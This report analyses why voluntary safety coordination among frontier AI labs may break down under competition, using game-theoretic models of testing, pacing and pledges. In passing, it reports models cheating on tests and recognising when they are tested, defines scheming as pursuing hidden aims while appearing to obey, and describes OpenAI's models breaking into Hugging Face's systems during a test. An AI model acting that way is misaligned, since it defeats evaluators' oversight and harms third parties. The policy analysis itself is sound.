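# Why voluntary safety coordination among frontier AI labs may fail under commercial competition

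## What labs do together on safety, and why competition may undo it

Frontier labs are companies that develop AI models among the most capable of the day. In the United States they include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI). They compete for customers, investors and staff, but they also cooperate on safety. Some have tested each other's models, most let outside bodies examine their models before release, and several have promised to follow common standards. Much of this cooperation rests on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that no law requires a company to keep.

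The cooperation grew closer in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging restraint in developing the most advanced systems, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk quickly backed it. Days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). He cited the airline industry as a precedent. Such arrangements raise a doubt familiar in economics, because a firm may want every firm to be careful and still gain by being a little less careful than the rest.

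Safety tests check a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and pre-deployment tests do this before the model's release. OpenAI asks outside evaluators to examine areas including biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement and scheming, which means pursuing a hidden aim while appearing to obey. Testers want to know, for example, whether a model can break into computer networks, do the research that would produce a stronger model, or help a novice make a pathogen. Testing methods are still immature. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being tested. Tests can also cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

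### Five forms of coordination and their price

In cross-testing, each lab runs its own safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, and The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* describes a further attempt. Each lab has to give the other access to its models and risk exposing secrets. Testers learn most when a model's safeguards are off, because it is hard to tell whether a model that refuses every dangerous request could fulfil one. Labs already make this concession to the US government. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* summarises agreements of May 2026 under which developers may hand over models with reduced or removed safeguards. Doing the same for a competitor is riskier, since its engineers can learn from a model's strengths as well as its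 dangers.

Shared tests by an outside body avoid that difficulty. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, reached testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and, as MeriTalk reported, added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware. METR, which is independent of government, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. A lab that agrees to outside testing gives up time before release, because the testers need time to study a nearly finished model. Labs can also refuse. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that Britain's AI Security Institute would not get to test new models from the two companies. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators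 test if an AI model is safe*, found that both companies were expanding their work with outside evaluators, amid questions about how sound the science is and how independent the evaluators are.

Information sharing means telling rivals, or a body that serves them all, about dangers a lab has found, such as a way around its safeguards or a model that acted against instructions. The lab gives up exclusive knowledge of its own failures, which may then reach customers, journalists and regulators. Claims Journal reported that a US Senate bill from Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would let AI companies exchange information on loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data. Each lab is tempted to free ride by learning from other labs' disclosures while making none of its own. An intermediary makes disclosure easier. For example, Anthropic,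 Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to nonpublic information about how they use them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

Common standards are shared rules on which tests a lab must run and which results should delay a release. A lab that adopts them gives up the freedom to decide these things for itself. So far, labs have written their own safety frameworks, which are published policies on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards, and each lab can change its own. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

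Pacing, the most demanding of the five, means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. Amodei called for this in his essay, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to support an international effort to build the necessary tools, as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts. Labs that slow down give up speed, which they compete on most directly. Anthropic gave up some speed alone in November 2026. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company was holding back a model to develop new protections and might extend the delay. A single lab can choose a delay of that size, but in a joint slowdown each lab would have to accept such delays repeatedly while relying on competitors to do the same. *Prizes, Shared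 Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes from a formal model that a voluntary pledge on speed achieves little unless it binds every lab.

### The race-to-the-bottom argument

In a race to the bottom, each competitor cuts safety effort because it expects rivals to cut theirs. The argument for expecting one among frontier labs has four premises.

1. Testing costs time.
2. Being early pays.
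3. Part of the harm from an unsafe model falls on people outside the lab that made it.
4. A lab cannot easily see how much its rivals are holding back.

If all four hold, each lab will test less than it would if it could count on the others, and together the labs will produce more risk than any of them wants.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, describe how competition can erode safety. If one company cuts safety spending to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and the others' places worsen, which gives them a reason to cut too, to regain their positions. Once they all have, the ranking is about where it started, but every company is building a riskier system than it would have under an agreement that everyone kept. In principle, the cuts can continue until winning is barely worth the risk the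 winner has taken on.

Testers' accounts support the premise about time. Some told Axios that they now get days with a model before release instead of weeks, and that they often share a single access point with a usage cap. The shorter testing window suggests that the weeks matter to labs, though the rising cost of computing power for larger tests may also explain it. Some testing could also happen before a model is finished. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, wants outside testing during training, because a misaligned model could already do damage inside the lab. This would take less time from the launch schedule but require a lab to open its development work to outsiders much sooner.

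It is hard to establish whether labs benefit from being first. Askell and colleagues note that a first mover may gain customers who find it hard to switch, and early access to scarce hardware, data and talent. But a follower can copy the leader's research, learn what the market wants and wait for regulation to settle, and some business scholars think these benefits often outweigh the leader's. The 2019 paper doesn't forecast which will prove larger, and analyses the more pessimistic cases, in which there is at least a moderate first-mover advantage. Even companies that expect to compete indefinitely have reason to hurry while the gap between them is small. Industry figures have also objected to restraint because a lab that slows down may lose commercial leadership to a rival, but they have an interest in saying so.

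Harm to outsiders is the best-established premise in general terms, since it follows from ordinary economics. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, whose errors fall mainly on the defendant, who did not buy it. A company also cannot pay more in damages than it owns, so it would not bear the full loss from a very large disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) adds that the pressure to survive makes AI start-ups even less careful about rare, extreme losses. The risk of being ruined by a catastrophe gives a lab some reason to be careful, but not enough, because it counts only its own stake while its decision also puts every other lab and the public at risk.

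Labs cannot easily see what their rivals do, because much of the relevant conduct happens in private. Outsiders can use a released model and read a published policy, but they cannot watch a lab decide to skip a test. They may also learn of a new capability only after a deployment lag, the time between a lab having the capability internally and outsiders being able to see it. Public programmes do not always help. In September 2026 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not released the voluntary testing framework it had completed in August. Askell and colleagues point to a parallel in arms control, where some parties have cited the difficulty of monitoring autonomous weapons as a reason to refuse strict rules.

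Different kinds of evidence reach different parts of the argument:

| Kind of evidence | What it can test |
|---|---|
| Formal models | Whether under-testing follows from the premises, and how much of it; the modeller assumes the premises |
| Experiments with people or language models | Whether players cut safety once the rules of a game fix the cost of care, the prize and the harm |
| The record of joint testing | How much time and access testing takes, and whether labs grant them |
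| Audits of earlier promises | Whether outsiders can see restraint, and whether it lasted under pressure |
| The 2026 agreements and competition law | Whether labs must, or may, show each other what they are doing |
| Experience in other industries | Whether inspection and liability can make a firm bear the harm it causes |

None of this evidence directly measures how much being early is worth. Measuring that would require data on how long customers stay with the lab that releases first, and on how much a few weeks' lead changes a lab's revenue or recruitment. Experiments cannot supply these data because the experimenter chooses the prize. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), for instance, players who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The result is evidence of how people act under that kind of pressure, but not of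 whether real labs face pressure as strong.

Even if all four premises hold, the outcome is not certain. Drug companies also profit from speed, but they do not generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, self-regulation, liability and customers together make those companies bear more of the cost of failure, which raises the minimum level of safety. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also warns against assuming that competition always reduces safety, since liability and the commercial value of a reliable product can change the result. Competition for staff and reputation may even lead labs to copy each other's safety practices, known as a race to the top.

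### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues turn the argument into a simple game in order to ask when it fails. Two labs each choose whether to develop responsibly ("cooperate") or not ("defect"). From one lab's point of view there are four outcomes. Call their values *a* if both cooperate, *b* if it cooperates alone, *c* if it defects alone and *d* if both defect. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the other lab cooperating. It then does better to cooperate when

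*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*.

Each term corresponds to a condition that makes cooperation more likely. The conditions come from the 2019 paper, and most of the examples come from more recent events.

- High trust (*p* is high). A lab is more likely to hold back if it expects its rival to do so. Cross-testing can build this expectation, because each side gets evidence about the other's care that does not depend on its press releases.
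- Shared upside (*a* is high). Labs gain from joint work whose results all of them can use, such as a common test for scheming or a shared defence against misuse.
- Low exposure (*b* is not much worse than the alternatives). A lab that delays a model by six weeks while its rivals carry on may lose some sales. A lab that stops for a year may lose its position. OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing with a careful project that was close to building human-level AI, and to help it, was an attempt to reduce this kind of loss for others.
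- Low advantage (*c* is low). Breaking ranks should bring little. It brings more when two labs' models are nearly equal, since a short head start can then decide who leads, and less when large customers refuse a model that no outside body has tested.
- Shared downside (*d* is low). If carelessness all round would be very bad for the labs themselves, they have more reason to avoid it. An accident at one lab could bring public anger and hard regulation down on all of them.

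Trust alone may not be enough to make labs cooperate. The inequality is equivalent to *p* × (*a* − *c*) > (1 − *p*) × (*d* − *b*). Suppose that a lab gains more from defecting alone than from mutual care (*c* > *a*), and that being the only careful lab is the worst outcome (*d* > *b*). The left side is then never positive and the right side never negative, so the lab would defect even if it were certain that its rival would not. Talks between executives and public statements of support mainly affect *p*. They can lead to cooperation only after something else, such as inspection, liability or customer demands, has made defecting less attractive.

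Repeated interaction can help labs cooperate. Labs release models repeatedly, so a lab that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate later, and Askell and colleagues therefore think that a single-round game makes the outlook seem too gloomy. The effect weakens if AI progress becomes so fast that one lead could settle the contest, because there would be no later round in which to punish cheating. They also acknowledge that they simplify. In practice, care comes in degrees, a company may defect by misjudging a risk rather than by deciding to, and a vague agreement can leave both sides unsure whether anyone has broken it. They assume that companies care only about profit, which they do not believe, in order to study a bad case. They use "cooperation" to refer only to the level of care, so labs that agree on a minimum of testing can still compete on price, quality and research.

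### How experts rate the danger

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which panellists answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see one another's ratings and reasons between rounds. 214 people completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. For each risk, panellists divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

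In the study, "competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing in ways that make unsafe releases more likely. This risk scored 3.49 out of 5 for expected severity, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. On average, the panel gave it a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as usual (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). With "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures, the figure fell to 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk. The panel may have thought racing unusually easy to restrain, or the drop may be large because the risk started high and had further to fall. Saeri and colleagues say that their design cannot separate the two explanations. They also left the countermeasures undefined, so panellists may have pictured anything from modest guidance to binding law.

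These ratings are informed opinions, and there are reasons to treat them with caution. Panellists rated severity only for risks in which they claimed expertise, and 68 of the 272 did so for competitive dynamics. Only nine panellists worked at frontier AI companies, so few had seen how a lab decides to release a model. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do, and specialists in a field often give higher odds to extreme outcomes than experienced forecasters do. When all the panellists picked the three risks that concerned them most, competitive dynamics did not make the top five. The category also includes races between states, not only rivalry between labs. The result is partly circular as well, because Saeri and colleagues cite the 2019 paper by Askell and colleagues to explain it, and many panellists probably already knew that paper's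 argument. A high score may reflect how widely experts accept the argument without adding much evidence for its premises.

The written comments are in some ways more useful than the averages because they show what panellists had in mind. One expected market forces to push firms into releasing models they privately knew were dangerous, as had happened in the car and chemical industries. Another counted a chatbot's role in a teenager's suicide as a product of competition, arguing that competing for users' attention rewards models that tell people what they want to hear. A third thought competitive pressure would be fairly easy to reduce, because developers all want to avoid what this panellist called "an AI Three Mile Island". They could set up a jointly owned insurance company, police each other through it and agree on minimum standards, with small nudges from government. The same panellist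 was less certain that anything similar would work between countries.

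## Models of a lab's choice between testing and speed

Askell and colleagues did not specify how much a lab values each of the four outcomes in their game. Depending on those values, the game can describe labs that skip tests whatever their rivals do, or labs that skip tests only because they fear being the only one still testing.

Suppose that two labs are about to release competing models. Each earns 10 before costs, in any unit of money, and testing costs 2. A lab that skips testing while its rival tests reaches customers first and takes 4 from the rival. Untested models also lead to accidents, public anger and hasty regulation, which hurt both labs. Each lab expects to lose 3 in this way if one of them skips and 6 if both do. The payoffs are as follows, with lab A's first:

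| | Lab B tests | Lab B skips |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A tests | 8, 8 | 1, 11 |
| Lab A skips | 11, 1 | 4, 4 |

A lab that skips testing alone gets 10 + 4 − 3 = 11, and its rival that tests gets 10 − 2 − 4 − 3 = 1. If B tests, A gets 11 by skipping and 8 by testing. If B skips, A gets 4 by skipping and 1 by testing. Skipping is worth 3 more either way, so A skips whatever it expects B to do, and B does the same. Each lab ends up with 4, when each would have gotten 8 if both had tested. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

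A lab that skips testing saves 2, wins or protects 4 in sales, and adds 3 to its own expected losses. Its rival loses 7 (4 in sales and 3 in harm), which the lab has no reason to count. Each lab therefore wants to free ride, benefiting from the testing its rival pays for without paying its own share. Competition for customers matters most in this example. If customers did not move to the faster lab, skipping would save a lab 2 but add 3 to its expected losses, and both labs would test out of self-interest. Making each lab pay for the harm it does to the other would only make it indifferent, because skipping would then bring 6 in savings and sales and 6 in losses from harm. The table leaves out harm to the public, so even the outcome that suits both labs best may involve too little testing.

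### When trust decides

If the expected harm rises to 7 for each lab when one skips testing and 10 when both do, two labs that test still get 8 each. A lab that skips alone now gets 7 and its rival gets −3, while two labs that skip get 0 each. A lab that expects its rival to test does better to test (8 against 7), and one that expects its rival to skip does better to skip (0 against −3). Both testing and both skipping are now stable, meaning neither lab can gain by changing its choice alone. This is a Stag Hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone.

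In this game, a lab should test only if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to test. A lab that is 70% sure would skip testing, even though it would prefer that both labs tested. Evidence about the rival can therefore change a lab's decision, which it can't do in the first game. Cross-testing and inspection may be enough if the problem is lack of trust, but solving free riding requires changing the payoffs. Askell and colleagues point out that any change that solves a Prisoner's Dilemma would also solve a Stag Hunt, but not the reverse. They add that a company that visibly trusts its rival more gives the rival a reason to trust it in return, and distrust spreads in the same way.

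A lab gains 6 by skipping testing, 2 in saved costs and 4 in sales, so it skips whenever doing so adds less than 6 to the harm it expects to suffer. In the second game, the first lab to skip adds 7 to that harm and the next adds only 3, so each lab tests only if it trusts the other to test. If the harm were instead 7 for one careless lab and 14 for two, testing would always pay, and trust would not matter. Large harm is therefore not enough to make trust decisive; one unsafe model must also do most of the damage. That may describe a model that escapes human control, but it fits less well with accidents to customers, which tend to add up.

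*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the discussion site LessWrong, applies similar reasoning to the decision to build superintelligence at all. If neither side builds, nothing changes. A side that builds alone wins if its AI does what it wants, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster. If *W* is the value of winning and *D* the size of the disaster, building alone is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is below *W* / (*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. When the chance of disaster is higher, each side would hold back if it were sure that the other would too. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad losing the race would be. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) similarly argues that going fast is not clearly in a developer's own interest.

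*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that the prospect of even an enormous disaster would deter no one. In its model, the risk enters every player's payoff in the same way and cancels out when a player compares waiting with deploying. The two arguments differ over whether restraint makes anyone safer, since the LessWrong post assumes that the danger disappears if both sides hold back. If a lab expects someone else to build the dangerous system anyway, its own restraint removes little risk, and the size of the disaster gives it little reason to wait. Even two labs that trust each other completely could face this problem if they expect a third lab to build the system.

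### Repeated releases and slow detection

Repetition can make cooperation possible even in the first game. Each lab could test until it finds out that the other has skipped, then skip in every later round. This threat is credible because skipping is the best reply to a rival that skips. Whether it deters cheating depends on the discount factor, *δ*, which is the weight a lab gives to the next round's profit compared with this round's. A lab that keeps testing gets 8 in every round, worth 8 / (1 − *δ*) in total. A lab that cheats gets 11 once and 4 in every later round, worth 11 + 4*δ* / (1 − *δ*). Testing is at least as good when *δ* is 3/7 (about 0.43) or more. This threshold is the cheat's initial gain (11 − 8 = 3) divided by the fall in its profit once its rival retaliates (11 − 4 = 7).

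If the rival needs *k* rounds to notice, the cheat collects 11 in each of them, and the condition becomes *δ*ᵏ ≥ 3/7. Slow detection therefore requires much more patience:

| Rounds before the rival notices | Lowest discount factor at which testing pays | Trust needed when the discount factor is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 8% |
| 2 | 0.65 | 18% |
| 4 | 0.81 | 39% |

The last column matters because repetition does not guarantee cooperation. If both labs skip testing in every round, neither gains by testing alone, so skipping remains stable. Repetition turns a free-riding problem into a trust problem, though usually an easier one than the Stag Hunt above. With a discount factor of 0.9 and detection after one round, a lab has reason to adopt a policy of testing until cheated if it sees at least an 8% chance that its rival has done the same. With detection after four rounds, the threshold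 rises to 39%.

The discount factor reflects both a lab's patience and the chance that there will be a next round worth playing. If a lab values next year's money at 95% of this year's but sees a 30% chance that one company will have won permanently by then, its discount factor is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. That is high enough to sustain cooperation if rivals discover cheating after two rounds, but not after four. Long deployment lags can give a lab several rounds of internal development before its rivals see anything. Faster inspection would make cooperation easier to sustain even if labs became no more patient.

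The calculation also assumes that labs never misread one another. If a lab mistakes a rival's shortened test for a skipped one, it retaliates, and cooperation ends for good. Askell and colleagues suggest some forgiveness to keep one error from starting a cycle of distrust, but this also reduces the penalty for deliberate cheating. People do seem to respond to a rival's past behavior, as the players in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* did. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, labs also choose whether to race or pause based on how far ahead they are.

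### More teams, more enmity, more knowledge

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) treats safety as a matter of degree in a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. The team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who succeeds, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

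In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and it values its own win *s* × *e* more than a rival's. But the cut also makes disaster more likely by *ε* in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. The two effects balance when *s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1. Greater enmity lowers safety because it makes winning more valuable. More teams also lower safety because each team is less likely to win, and therefore less likely to face danger from its own AI, so it loses less by taking risks.

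The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 2:

| | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the risk because it lets teams see when a gamble is worth taking. A team that knows only its own capability skimps on safety if it is weak. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to 1, so a leader with a rival close behind takes little care.

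Two of these effects have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, adding teams can make the race safer. With enmity at 0.5 and *μ* at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. Full knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when both enmity and *μ* are low, though complete ignorance is always at least as safe as either.

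In this model, knowing more about each other's progress can make both labs less safe, which complicates joint safety testing. A lab that tests a rival's system may learn how careful the rival is, which can build trust, but it may also learn how far ahead or behind the rival is. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the secrecy that lowers risk can also hinder trust. An outside body could avoid part of the problem by reporting whether a lab had met a standard without revealing how capable its system was, but labs would still learn about each other's progress from released products.

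In the model, there is a single race with one winner, and only the winner's safety determines whether disaster follows. Each unit of safety also reduces speed by one unit. If precautions slow a lab very little compared with differences in talent and computing power, *μ* is high and the danger is small. Whether this is so depends on how much a lab loses by spending weeks on testing, which the model cannot be used to determine. Armstrong and colleagues defended the case of complete ignorance in 2013 on the grounds that nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That case has limited relevance now because labs can see how their rivals' released models score on public tests.

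### Pledges with penalties

Suppose each lab in the worked example can sign a promise to test, and a signer caught skipping the test pays a fine. In the first game, if every skipped test is detected, any fine above 3 makes skipping worse than testing. If only one in four is detected, the fine has to be above 12, which is more than the cheating lab earns in that round.

Labs also need a reason to sign. If signers test no matter what others do, a lab does best by staying out, for a payoff of 11. If signers test only alongside other signers, a lab that stays out faces a rival that also skips testing, and gets 4 instead of the 8 it could have had by signing. An adjustment clause in a safety framework works similarly, letting a company relax a safeguard if a rival releases a comparable model without it.

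Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, studied conditional pledges of this kind. In their model, pairs of developers race over many rounds towards a large prize. Safe developers pay for precautions, while unsafe ones pay nothing and move faster. A disaster may wipe out everything an unsafe developer has gained. Developers do not calculate their best move but tend to copy whoever is doing better, and the researchers work out which strategies become common. There are five:

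- sign, keep the promise and punish partners who break it;
- sign and keep the promise, but leave punishment to others;
- sign and cheat;
- refuse to sign and take risks openly;
- refuse to sign but act safely anyway.

Punishment slows development for both the cheat and the developer that punishes it. In another version, an institution outside the race, such as the European Union, punishes cheats, so no competitor has to slow itself down to punish another.

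The outcome depends on the chance of disaster. When unsafe developers move one and a half times as fast as safe ones, both developers do better on average by taking risks if the chance of disaster is below 33%. Above 78%, safe conduct spreads without help. Between these values is a dilemma zone, where both would do better if both were safe, but risk-taking spreads. When developers can sign a safety pledge, open risk-takers dominate at low risk, developers that sign and punish cheats dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and developers that act safely without signing dominate at high risk. If punishment hurts the punisher a lot and the cheat only a little, some developers sign and cheat.

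Han and colleagues compared voluntary pledges with blanket regulation that punishes all unsafe conduct, whether or not the developer has promised anything. If that punishment is easy to impose and effective, it suppresses risk-taking even where both developers would gain from taking the risk. If it is weak, it leaves more unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone than pledges do. Pledges also do not require a regulator to work out in advance how dangerous a technology is, because developers can decline to sign where the danger is low. This is an advantage early in a technology's life, when there is little evidence on which to base a rule.

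The case for letting developers opt out assumes that a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. A 30% chance of disaster can then be worth taking, because the developer loses only its own winnings. If the disaster also hit rivals or the public, openly refusing to sign would not justify the risk. The case for pledges also depends on someone noticing that a developer has broken its promise and then slowing it down. One AI company has no obvious way to slow another's research. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to the developer's reputation might work instead, and that legal contracts could enforce the promises.

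In this model, "voluntary" means only that a developer is free not to join. Once it joins, it faces a penalty for breaking its commitment. A voluntary commitment without a penalty is weaker, because a lab that makes one in the first game still gains 3 by breaking it.

### The number of labs and the size of their budgets

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm must divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the number of firms grows while the industry's total resources stay fixed, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in catastrophe.

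When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. A firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. The same reasoning could explain why executives call for industry-wide rules while investing heavily in the race. Common limits would relieve their firms of pressure to keep up.

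In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number of firms. Below that number, extra resources may make AGI safer because each firm can spend more on safety as well as on capability, so limiting computing power could increase the danger. Consolidation can reduce risk in some cases, but the model does not support a general rule that having fewer labs with fewer resources is safer.

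The finding that more firms mean more speed depends partly on the fixed pool. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each new lab brings its own computing power. If the industry's total danger at a given level of research stays the same regardless of the number of labs, each lab still races harder as that number grows. Two labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, because Li Gan set the strength of competition so that three labs would put in 50%. If each new lab instead adds danger of its own, each may do less research as the number grows, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated, which range from one lab to five.

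Competition can also make firms too slow. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may deploy too early in order to be first, especially when their technologies are closely related. But a firm may instead hold back so that it can learn from its rivals' experiments without running its own. If every firm waits for another to go first, too few enter the market. A lab that delays a release may be free riding in this way, so the delay alone is poor evidence that the lab is being careful.

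The models also differ on how rivals respond when one lab slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago Harris. In Gan's model, the response depends on how large the prize for leading is compared with what each lab would be worth without it. If one of *N* evenly matched labs slows down slightly, the others slow down only if the prize is more than *N* × (*N* − 2) times that worth, and they speed up if it is smaller. With two labs, any prize is large enough. With three, it must be more than 3 times a lab's worth without the prize, and with five, more than 15 times.

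## Models of rival labs that adjust their speed over time

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause in AI development if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an agreement to slow down would be very hard to enforce. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026), begins with this exchange and asks why coordination is hard. Labs that can watch their rivals and change speed in response may be able to enforce an agreement themselves.

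Most of the models described so far cannot settle this, because each lab chooses only once. Two papers from autumn 2026 model how the danger changes during a race, and their conclusions seem to conflict. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh show that two labs interested only in profit can sometimes keep each other to a safe pace. Li Gan concludes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that restraint achieves little unless a rule binds every lab.

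### A race against a rising safety threshold

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two labs can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), and a lab's capability is the total of its past progress. A safety threshold, representing alignment research and institutional readiness, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. A lab's capability can therefore grow faster than the threshold, but the lab can also slow down or pause to let the threshold catch up.

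A disaster can happen only while the more capable lab is above the threshold. During that time, both labs face a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both labs' profits. Because the risk lasts as long as the leading lab is above the threshold, a pause removes it only once safety has caught up.

Advancing at full speed raises a lab's own profit at rate *α* and lowers its rival's at rate *β*. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both labs' profits grow if both advance at full speed. The model sets development costs to zero.

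Suppose that the labs start level with each other and exactly on the threshold, and that the hazard rate above it is a constant, *λ*. If they pace, both move at speed *g* and stay on the threshold. Their profits grow at rate *g*(*α* − *β*), with no danger. A stream of profit that starts at 1, grows at rate *q* and is discounted at rate *r* is worth 1/(*r* − *q*), so pacing is worth

1 / (*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)).

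If both race, profits grow faster, at *α* − *β*, but the labs may not survive to earn them. The hazard rate works like additional discounting, and racing is worth

1 / (*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*).

Comparing the two denominators shows that pacing pays both labs at least as much as racing when

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The left side is the danger that pacing avoids, and the right side is the growth in profit that both labs give up.

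For example, suppose a lab's own full-speed progress adds 20% a year to its profit, its rival's subtracts 10%, safety advances at half the labs' full speed, and the labs discount the future at 30% a year. (These are the values in one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical cases if their unit of time is a decade.) Pacing is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05), or 4 years of current profit. With a hazard rate of 9% a year, racing is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + 0.09), or about 3.45 years. Pacing and racing are worth the same when the hazard rate is 5%.

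### When pacing is stable

That calculation compares two outcomes that the labs can reach only together, but each lab controls only its own speed. Whether pacing or racing is stable therefore depends on what a lab gains by changing its speed while the others keep theirs.

A lab that races can always get at least the value of joint racing, because its rival cannot go faster than it does. In the example, joint racing is worth more than pacing if the hazard rate is below 5%, so either lab would leave a pacing arrangement. The hazard rate at which pacing becomes stable is therefore the same as the rate at which it becomes worth more than joint racing, (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

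Slowing down alone pays only at a higher hazard rate than slowing down together. Suppose a lab has a small lead over a rival that will race whatever happens. By slowing down to the speed of safety, the leader gives up (1 − *g*)*α* of its profit growth, or 10% a year in the example, and avoids the hazard until its rival catches up. The rival's progress reduces the leader's profit by the same amount whether or not the leader slows down, so slowing down alone pays only if the hazard rate is above 10%. When both labs slow down, each recovers half of what it gives up because its rival also advances more slowly, so joint pacing pays from a hazard rate of 5%.

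| Hazard rate above the threshold | Value of pacing together (years of current profit) | Value of racing together | Which is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% a year | 4.00 | 4.35 | Only racing |
| 9% a year | 4.00 | 3.45 | Both |
| 12% a year | 4.00 | 3.13 | Only pacing |

In the middle region, between 5% and 10%, both labs would prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. For example, if a leader on the threshold is one year of full-speed progress ahead and slows down, its rival catches up in two years. Slowing down is worth 3.70 years of profit to the leader if the rival then paces too, but only 3.40 if the rival keeps racing, compared with 3.45 for racing from the start. Slowing down is therefore more profitable than racing only if the rival paces once it catches up, so the outcome depends on trust, much as in a Stag Hunt.

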